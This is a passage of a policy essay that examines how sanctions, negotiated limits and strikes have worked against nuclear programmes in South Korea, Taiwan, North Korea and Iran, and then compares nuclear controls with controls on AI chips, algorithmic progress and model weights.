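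The United States knew about this largely from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director. In January 1988 the CIA brought Chang and his family to America. Chiang died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme, as ABC 17 News recounts. Taiwan by then had six nuclear power reactors that ran on imported fuel. Refusing would have risked the loss of that fuel, imports for its defence industry and the support of its closest ally. Taiwan shut the research reactor permanently and filled the secret plant with concrete.

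The pressure succeeded, but it took twelve years and unusually good information. The United States had inspectors in Taiwan's laboratories and at least one informant, yet Taiwan still resumed the work for a time. If the United States had threatened Taiwan once and then trusted its promise to stop, it would probably have failed.

### Sanctions that nobody sees

Nicholas Miller uses these two cases to argue that sanctions on nuclear programmes work better than they seem to. His paper *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* combines the cases with a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of the times the United States imposed such sanctions.

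Before the late 1970s, Miller argues, a government planning a bomb could reasonably hope that the United States would overlook it. Laws that Congress passed from 1976 to 1978 made the threat of sanctions credible by requiring the president to cut off aid or nuclear exports in defined circumstances, unless he used a waiver. Miller finds that American sanctions have since failed to halt programmes already under way, but have deterred other governments from starting them. The governments most likely to hold back are those that depend most on the United States for trade and security.

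A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. The United States announces that it will punish anyone who tries to build one. Fourteen of the dependent governments decide not to start. The fifteenth starts a programme because it thinks the threat is a bluff, and the five other governments start because they have little to lose. The United States imposes sanctions on all six, and only the dependent one gives up.

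The policy prevented or ended 15 of 20 programmes (75 per cent), but the sanctions themselves succeeded in only one case out of six (17 per cent). The difference is a selection effect. The governments that sanctions would hurt most avoid them, so the sanctions fall mainly on governments that can bear them.

The example also shows how the argument could be wrong. If those 14 governments had never wanted a bomb, the United States would still have had one success in six, but its threat would have stopped only one programme. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher has to look at which countries start programmes and whether that changed once the threat became credible. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. Miller describes the regimes that pursued the bomb after the late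 1970s as insulated and inward-looking, which is what the theory predicts.

This is good evidence, though the numbers are small and supplier controls were tightening in the same years. Andrew Coe had earlier argued that the superpowers colluded to restrain their allies. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, he accepts that American sanctions have been effective but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union's role. American officials worried, for example, that a South Korean bomb would lead the Soviets or the Chinese to give nuclear weapons to North Korea.

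South Korea and Taiwan do not fit the general finding perfectly, because both had already started their programmes. The likely explanation is that they began before the threat was credible and reconsidered once it was. South Korea dropped the French plant about five months before Congress passed the first of the new laws, so those laws can't have been the cause. But Park already faced a credible threat, because members of Congress had made clear that they would probably block the reactor credits unless South Korea cancelled.

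### Threats or guarantees?

Another explanation is that allies give up the bomb because they feel safe under American protection. This is partly right, since both programmes grew out of fears that the protection would end. Park's programme began after the troop withdrawal, and the fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 probably made him more determined. Taiwan resumed its work in the decade after it lost its defence treaty.

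But better protection does not explain why the programmes stopped. Burr records that in the summer of 1975 two National Security Council staff members told Kissinger the basic problem was South Korea's wish for long-term nuclear guarantees "and our inability to provide them". They warned that blocking the plant would still leave South Korea with reasons to want a bomb, but the United States blocked it anyway. Taiwan is even stronger evidence, because the American commitment to it was weaker in 1988, when it closed its programme, than in 1976. The Institute for Science and International Security, which favours pressure on other countries too, concludes that a government can give up a weapons programme without first resolving its security problems.

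The two explanations overlap, however, because a threat to withdraw protection works only if the ally values that protection. Guarantees made these allies less eager for a bomb and also gave the United States something to take away. A protector that makes such threats too often may convince its ally that it needs a bomb, which may be why Habib and Lord did not include open threats to the alliance in their plan.

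The method works only on countries that depend on the state threatening them, and those are rarely the countries that worry that state most. Miller's results imply this, and so does the later record of sanctions on North Korea and Iran. Pakistan did depend on American aid, but the United States waived its sanctions when it needed Pakistan's help.

Dependence can also shrink if another seller appears. Habib and Lord thought South Korea was holding out partly because it expected to buy reactors from someone else, and French salesmen were visiting. American leverage would have been much weaker if France had insisted on completing its sale or Canada had offered reactors without conditions. Similarly, a country that relies on American AI chips is dependent only until it can buy good enough ones elsewhere.

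### South Korea since 2023

Most South Koreans now support having their own nuclear weapons. The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) put support at 80 per cent, up from 76.2 per cent in 2025 and the highest since the institute began asking in 2010. In August 2026 Gallup Korea found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). The gap between the two polls suggests that wording or method affects the results considerably.

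Both threats and guarantees seem to affect these opinions. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay non-nuclear. In one series of polls, support for a bomb fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent after the declaration, then rose to 71.4 per cent a year later, as The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports. The reassurance seems to have worn off quickly. A separate 2023 survey found about 60 per cent support, but only 36 or 37 per cent when the question mentioned sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*.

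The Asan poll also found that 97.1 per cent support the alliance with the United States. Many South Koreans evidently want both the bomb and the alliance, but Park found in 1976 that he might have to choose between them. People closer to the decision are more cautious. In a CSIS survey of officials, legislators, scholars and business leaders in early 2024, 66 per cent did not favour nuclear weapons, according to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*.

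American policy on enrichment and reprocessing has softened. Under a 2015 agreement, South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel that the United States has supplied. In November 2025, after a summit between President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung, the two governments announced that the United States would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

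An enrichment plant would make South Korea's power stations less dependent on foreign fuel, which is a reasonable commercial aim. It would also give the country its own means of making fissile material, which Park tried to buy from France, and weaken one of the threats that stopped him.

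## North Korea and Iran: negotiated limits followed by pressure

North Korea and Iran had no alliance with the United States and bought little from it, so the threats that worked on South Korea and Taiwan would have had little effect on them. American governments negotiated limits instead. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in 1994 and Iran cut back its enrichment in 2016, in return for benefits and under IAEA inspection. Each agreement collapsed after a new American president took office, and sanctions followed. The United States and Israel later bombed Iran.

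North Korea and Iran come closer than any other nuclear cases to a before-and-after test of governance and denial. The test is still rough, because engineers in both countries kept learning and would have become more capable under any policy.

### North Korea's fuel rods

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times, and so had probably produced more. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

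In the spring of 1994 North Korean technicians unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon, destroying much of the evidence of how they had run it. The rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps five bombs. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the site, but an attack might have started a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme.

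The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea would shut down the reactor and its reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, leave the fuel rods in storage and remain in the NPT. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors to be built by a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. Both governments would move towards normal relations.

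Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but the operator has to shut them down to remove the fuel, which inspectors would notice. North Korea would also have had to import the fuel. The offer was a form of managed sharing that would have created the kind of dependence Miller thinks keeps nuclear energy programmes peaceful.

The negotiators divided the exchange into steps to deal with the problem of sequence. North Korea had to account for its earlier plutonium only after much of the first reactor was built, but before the key nuclear parts arrived. Until then, inspectors could confirm that the plants were idle but could not determine how much plutonium North Korea already had. American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

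### How each side fell short

Republicans who disliked the Framework won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing. The oil often arrived late because money was short. The consortium building the reactors, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Washington kept most of its economic sanctions until 2000, and the two governments never opened the liaison offices they had promised.

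North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen throughout, but it was also buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network. This breached the Framework, which committed it to carrying out a 1992 agreement with South Korea in which both countries had renounced enrichment.

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. The Americans thought the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote afterwards that the intelligence was the hammer he had wanted for shattering the Framework. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras in December, expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 announced that it was leaving the NPT, which no other member has done. It then separated the plutonium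 from the 8,000 rods.

The Americans were right that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, but they probably overestimated its progress. The CIA expected a plant that could make enough for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade. In 2007 intelligence officials said they were less confident, and outsiders first saw a working plant in November 2010. The United States had ended a working freeze on plutonium, which North Korea could turn into bombs within months, because of a uranium project that was probably years from producing anything. Ignoring the breach would have taught North Korea that cheating was safe, but the United States could have demanded an end to enrichment while continuing to supply oil.

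### Tests and sanctions

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, mainly on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods. Talks among six governments then produced another partial shutdown, and in 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The talks failed over how to verify North Korea's nuclear declaration. The country expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second device in May.

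North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, the last in September 2017. By the end of that month the UN Security Council had banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil. China's imports from North Korea fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures. The economic pressure was severe, but North Korea already had bombs and long-range missiles. President Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019 without agreeing on limits. In March 2024 Russia, which has bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

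The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough fissile material for up to 40 more. Any such estimate is uncertain because outsiders must infer the output of enrichment plants that no inspector has entered.

### Iran before the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, using centrifuge technology from Khan's network. Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in 2003 to suspend enrichment, and began voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol that December. Iran wanted to keep a small pilot plant, but the Europeans, backed by the United States, wanted it to have none. Iran resumed enrichment and stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, six months after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president.

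The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, four of them with sanctions. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and American penalties on foreign banks deterred other customers. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Over the same years its installed centrifuges increased from a few hundred to about 19,000.

Serious bargaining began in 2013, after the United States accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Sanctions arguably got Iran to negotiate by hurting its economy, but they did not get it to give up enrichment. The West settled for a far larger programme than the one it had refused to allow ten years earlier.

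### The limits and the one-year target

Iran signed the deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and it took effect the following January. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use (about 203 kilograms of uranium). For ten years, it could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Iran also had an unfinished reactor at Arak that would have been good at making plutonium. It removed the reactor's core and filled the core with concrete.

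Inspectors could follow uranium from the mine onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused them entry to an undeclared site, a commission of the deal's members could order access. The whole process could take up to 24 days. Iran, Russia and China together did not have enough votes to block such an order.

The negotiators also ensured that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block penalties for a breach, which Baruch had hoped to achieve by removing the veto. Any party could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so let the sanctions return.

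The limits were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more, up from two or three months. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and:

breakout time = work still needed ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

Starting from natural uranium, and discarding waste at 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a plant needs about 5,360 units to produce one significant quantity at 90 per cent. Uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent has had part of that work done, and the permitted stock would have saved about 945 units. One of Iran's old centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550:

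(5,360 − 945) ÷ 4,550 ≈ 0.97 years

The real estimates were more complicated, because Iran could have brought machines out of storage and would have needed time to connect them. But the sum shows why the deal limited the number of machines, the stock and the enrichment level together. The level matters because most of the work is over long before the uranium reaches weapons grade. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 26 at 3.67 per cent enrichment, 4 at 20 per cent and less than one at 60 per cent. Starting from uranium at 60 per cent, the same 5,060 machines would need only about ten days, or 126 units of work, to produce enough for one bomb.

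### After the American withdrawal

Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire, and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried and failed to preserve its trade. Iran then began to exceed the limits in steps. It started enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

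*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium was still growing in November 2024. By June 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 50 times the old limit, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to 60 per cent, a level no other country without nuclear weapons has reached under the NPT. The 60 per cent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

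| Date | Country | Material | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | North Korea | 25–30 kg of plutonium in stored fuel rods, and perhaps 1–2 bombs' worth already separated | Continuous at the frozen plants |
| 2003 | North Korea | Plutonium from the rods separated | None |
| Early 2025 | North Korea | About 50 warheads, and material for up to 40 more | None since 2009 |
| 2013 | Iran | Uranium at up to 20 per cent; breakout 2–3 months | Declared nuclear sites |
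| January 2016 | Iran | At most 203 kg of uranium, at up to 3.67 per cent; breakout about a year | Declared sites, mines and centrifuge workshops, and others on request |
| November 2024 | Iran | 182 kg at 60 per cent; breakout a week or two | Declared nuclear sites |
| 13 June 2025 | Iran | 440.9 kg at 60 per cent; breakout probably under a week | Stopped that day |
| November 2026 | Iran | Unknown | Bushehr power station only |

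Breakout time covers only the production of fissile material. Iran would also have had to build a device, which by most estimates would have taken several months to more than a year. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its leaders had not restarted the weapons work they suspended in 2003.

### Promises that a new government can cancel

Neither agreement was a treaty. President Obama did not submit the Iran deal to the Senate, where he could not have won the two-thirds majority a treaty requires. In March 2015, before the deal was finished, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". When President Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked him to guarantee that the United States would not leave again under his successor, which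 he could not do.

A treaty would have been only somewhat safer, since American presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties too. Iran also ended its suspension of enrichment after its own change of president, and North Korea broke its promise on enrichment without any change of government.

Physical steps were more durable. The large North Korean reactors decayed during the freeze and never operated, and Iran could not easily recover the reactor core it had filled with concrete or the roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium it shipped to Russia in 2015. But Iran's surplus centrifuges went into storage under seal, and the United States could restore its sanctions with a signature. The two sides probably would not have reached an agreement without keeping these ways to reverse course, because a government that doubts the other side will not give up its own first.

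### Did the agreements work?

Defenders of the agreements can point to their results while in force. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. It also permanently lost the potential output of its two larger reactors, which could have produced well over 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, or at least 25 significant quantities. Iran stayed about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb until after the United States left the deal. Verification in Iran was also cheap. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the Additional Protocol there at €10.4 million a year.

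The critics answer that the agreements gave concessions in exchange for delay and left both governments able to resume. North Korea took the oil while preparing a second route to the bomb. Iran kept its engineers and could test better centrifuges under the deal. The limit on the number of centrifuges running would have begun to lift in January 2026, and Iran could then have built a much larger industry with the world's approval. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, also note that the IAEA investigated Iran's past covert work from 2002 to 2015, paused while the deal was in effect, and resumed in 2019.

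The critics are right that the capability survived, and North Korea's cheating is a serious problem for anyone who thinks inspecting known plants is enough. But the critics need to identify an alternative that did better, and pressure did worse in both countries. North Korea went from a frozen stock to a nuclear test in less than four years, and Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week.

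Supporters of pressure reply that nobody applied it consistently. China kept buying Iranian oil, American enforcement slackened after 2021, and Iran made all its 60 per cent uranium after Trump's first term. That is a fair point about the later growth in enrichment. But Iran passed the deal's limits and started enriching to 20 per cent before Trump left office, when the pressure was at its strongest. Denial also depends on how far allies and rivals will actually cooperate, and China and Russia had less reason to cooperate after 2018 than before 2015.

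The value of delay also depends on how governments use the time. The United States used little of it to address why North Korea and Iran wanted the option to build a bomb.

### The strikes of June 2025

As a last resort, a state pursuing denial can try to destroy equipment that it could not stop a rival from obtaining. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the agency's report two weeks earlier had found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, saying that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

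The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The attacks also hit the plants that turn uranium into gas for centrifuges and into metal. The Pentagon thought they had set the programme back one to two years.

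In twelve days, the attackers wrecked equipment that Iran had built up through two decades of sanctions, but nobody outside Iran can say what happened to the uranium. The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and it has not seen any of it since. That stock is still dangerous even with most of the centrifuges destroyed, because a single group of 174 of Iran's newer machines, each doing about five units of enrichment work a year, could turn some of it into one bomb's worth in under two months. Such a plant could fit in a small building, so Kemp's warning that centrifuges are hard to detect applies especially strongly here.

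### What happened to the inspections

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for the inspectors' return. Inspectors went back to many of the undamaged sites, as the IAEA (2025) reported that November, but did not get into the bombed ones.

Meanwhile, on 28 August, Britain, France and Germany had triggered the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, seven weeks before it was due to expire. The sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refuse to recognise them. The procedure worked as designed, since neither country could veto it, but it did not bring the inspectors back. On 20 November, the IAEA's Board demanded full information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

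Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, gave Iran's view in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* that the attacks had caused the situation. He was not a neutral source, but the order of events partly supports him. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, yet they were still measuring its enriched uranium until the bombing started. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judges that the strikes badly damaged international verification as well as the nuclear programme.

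Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and the inspection did not take place. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. In February 2026 satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly at the tunnel entrance. Another possible site for rebuilding is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex named in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

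### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil.

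A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to reach a final agreement, according to *Timeline* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under the memorandum Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution is a sensible first step, because it lengthens breakout time and inspectors can confirm it. But the United States could reverse the waivers as quickly as it did in 2018, so Iran had reason to doubt they would last.

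The memorandum failed within weeks. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes American strikes in retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the strait. Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, Iran stopped meeting its obligations ten days later, and the United States imposed new sanctions in August.

The war also endangered power reactors. Iran reported attacks at its Bushehr site, where satellite images showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station then needed backup diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

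### Does bombing change a government's mind?

Israel's two earlier attacks on reactors had different results. Iraq, which had its own scientists and a leader with time to use them, put far more money and people into its nuclear work after the 1981 raid. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack had turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Syria, which had depended heavily on North Korean help and was soon in a civil war, is not known to have tried again after the 2007 attack.

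Iran resembles Iraq more closely in this respect. It has thousands of trained people, although Israel has killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. Its leaders can also see that the United States twice attacked Iran when it had no bomb but has not attacked nuclear-armed North Korea. That contrast, like Libya's experience, gives them a reason to want a bomb. But the attacks may also have discouraged them from building one, by convincing them that foreign intelligence agencies would discover the project before it was finished. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb, but the inspectors best placed to notice are no longer there.

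Force can still be useful if it leads to better inspection, as it did in Iraq after 1991, but Iran has not agreed to such inspection. In the quarter before its Board met in November 2026, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

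On the same day, 19 November, Trump suggested that any decision on new major strikes would wait until 2027 (Holland, 2026, *Trump says no rush on Iran decision, looks to next year*). The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). When Grossi said in June that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, Iran replied that this could happen only after a final deal (AP, 2026, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*). But a final deal on the uranium can't be reliable until inspectors have found it, which they have not yet done.

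## How AI differs from nuclear technology as a thing to control

A nuclear bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material, as it did in 1945, which is why inspectors are still looking for Iran's uranium. The chips AI needs are also hard to make, but the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a finished model is easy to copy.

### Chips and uranium

The supply of advanced AI chips is extremely concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, dominates design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Reactor fuel, by comparison, comes from about a dozen countries. Ownership is concentrated too. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

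Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe those as scarce raw materials found in few places, and say that Chinese companies can eventually learn to make good chips. This contrast understates the similarity between nuclear materials and chips. Natural uranium is fairly common, but plutonium and enriched uranium have to be manufactured. Suppliers restricted them mainly by restricting the plants that make them, and chip factories are the same kind of bottleneck.

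Horowitz and Kahn's argument about substitution is stronger. An AI developer can partly make up for fewer or worse chips with better software, whereas a bomb-maker has no substitute for fissile material.

AI chips become outdated, which helps the supplier. Plutonium from 1960 would still work in a bomb, but AI chips have improved by 49 per cent a year in performance per dollar since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. If a country relied on chips it had stockpiled in 2023, its rivals would get about 3.3 times as much computing for the same money by 2026.

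### The falling cost of a fixed capability

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that AI software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. By his definition, a tenfold improvement means that a developer can match a 2025 model in 2026 with a tenth of the computing power.

Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of threefold or fourfold a year. One is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributed about a factor of three to better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. It measures how fast the minimum computing power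 used to reach each level of capability fell. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive the result, because almost any successor looks efficient beside them.

Even the low estimates matter for control. Suppose a training run uses $500 million of computing, and chips go on improving by 49 per cent a year. The cost of matching it after *t* years is:

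$500 million ÷ (yearly software gain × 1.49)^*t*

| Yearly software gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $168 million | $56 million | $19 million |
| 10-fold | $34 million | $2.3 million | $150,000 |
| 50-fold | $7 million | $90,000 | $1,200 |

These figures leave out salaries and data, and the bottom row is hard to believe. But even at the slowest rate, the computing bill falls by 96 per cent in three years.

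Two of Ho's explanations for the fall suggest that a country short of chips would catch up more slowly than this. Some of the gain comes from distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the computing. But the follower needs access to the leader's model, which the leader can restrict. Other gains grow with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Developers limited to small runs would benefit less from such innovations.

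Nuclear technology has never improved nearly this fast. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium, and Iran took more than a decade to move from its first centrifuges to machines that do about five times as much work. A limit of 3.67 per cent enrichment will mean the same thing in 2030 as it did in 2015. By contrast, a rule covering every training run above a set amount of computing would catch less each year. At Ho's rate, regulators would have to cut the threshold by a factor of ten every year to keep catching the same capability, and would soon be checking universities and ordinary businesses.

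### Copies, companies and degrees

Pakistan and Libya still had hard engineering to do after they obtained centrifuge technology. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has a finished product and needs only the chips to run it, often not many. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

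Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs and have owned every one since. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models produced by firms in 2023 and two produced by governments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The historian Adam Tooze wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin in October 2026 that the truly new thing about the danger from AI is that it came out of the business of search engines and advertising.

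Companies usually want as many customers as they can get, which conflicts with a policy of denial. But Khan's European suppliers were also companies, and governments restricted their trade by regulating firms within their own borders. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could regulate most frontier AI development if they chose to.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the two technologies become valuable in different ways. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI becomes more useful as it improves. The distinction is broadly right, although Iran, which had never built a bomb, won relief from sanctions in 2015 by giving up part of its capacity to make one. Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024.

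A supplier trying to stop a country from getting its first bomb either succeeds or fails, whereas one that keeps a rival a year behind in AI has achieved something but has to repeat the effort every year. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. If it is correct, a lead of a few months could matter far more than they suppose.

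### What outsiders can see

A frontier data centre is harder to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, which can fit in a small building. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch's dashboard. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build.

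It is much harder to see what a data centre is doing than a nuclear facility. Enrichment and bomb tests leave physical traces, but training a model leaves nothing comparable. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others could observe, while a bystander cannot see AI being used. A commentary in the American military affairs publication War on the Rocks notes that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

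### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study why governments manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They start from a trade-off in arms control agreements, which have to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that a rival learns other military or commercial secrets.

Technologies can be compared on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors will see much more than they came to check.

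| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: talks but no agreements |

A technology can move on these scales over time, as rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans asked for inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellites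 moved in the opposite direction in the 1970s as they took on many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of 29 historical episodes. However, they coded the episodes themselves, and some of the supporting cases are weak tests of the theory. For example, they count the absence of a treaty limiting motor vehicles as strong support, though governments probably never wanted one.

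They classify civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart, because the same plants make reactor fuel and bomb material. They argue that countries accept intrusive inspections because nuclear technology is so isolated from their other industries and defences. In 1967, for example, West German officials complained that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention any risk to the rest of their defences.

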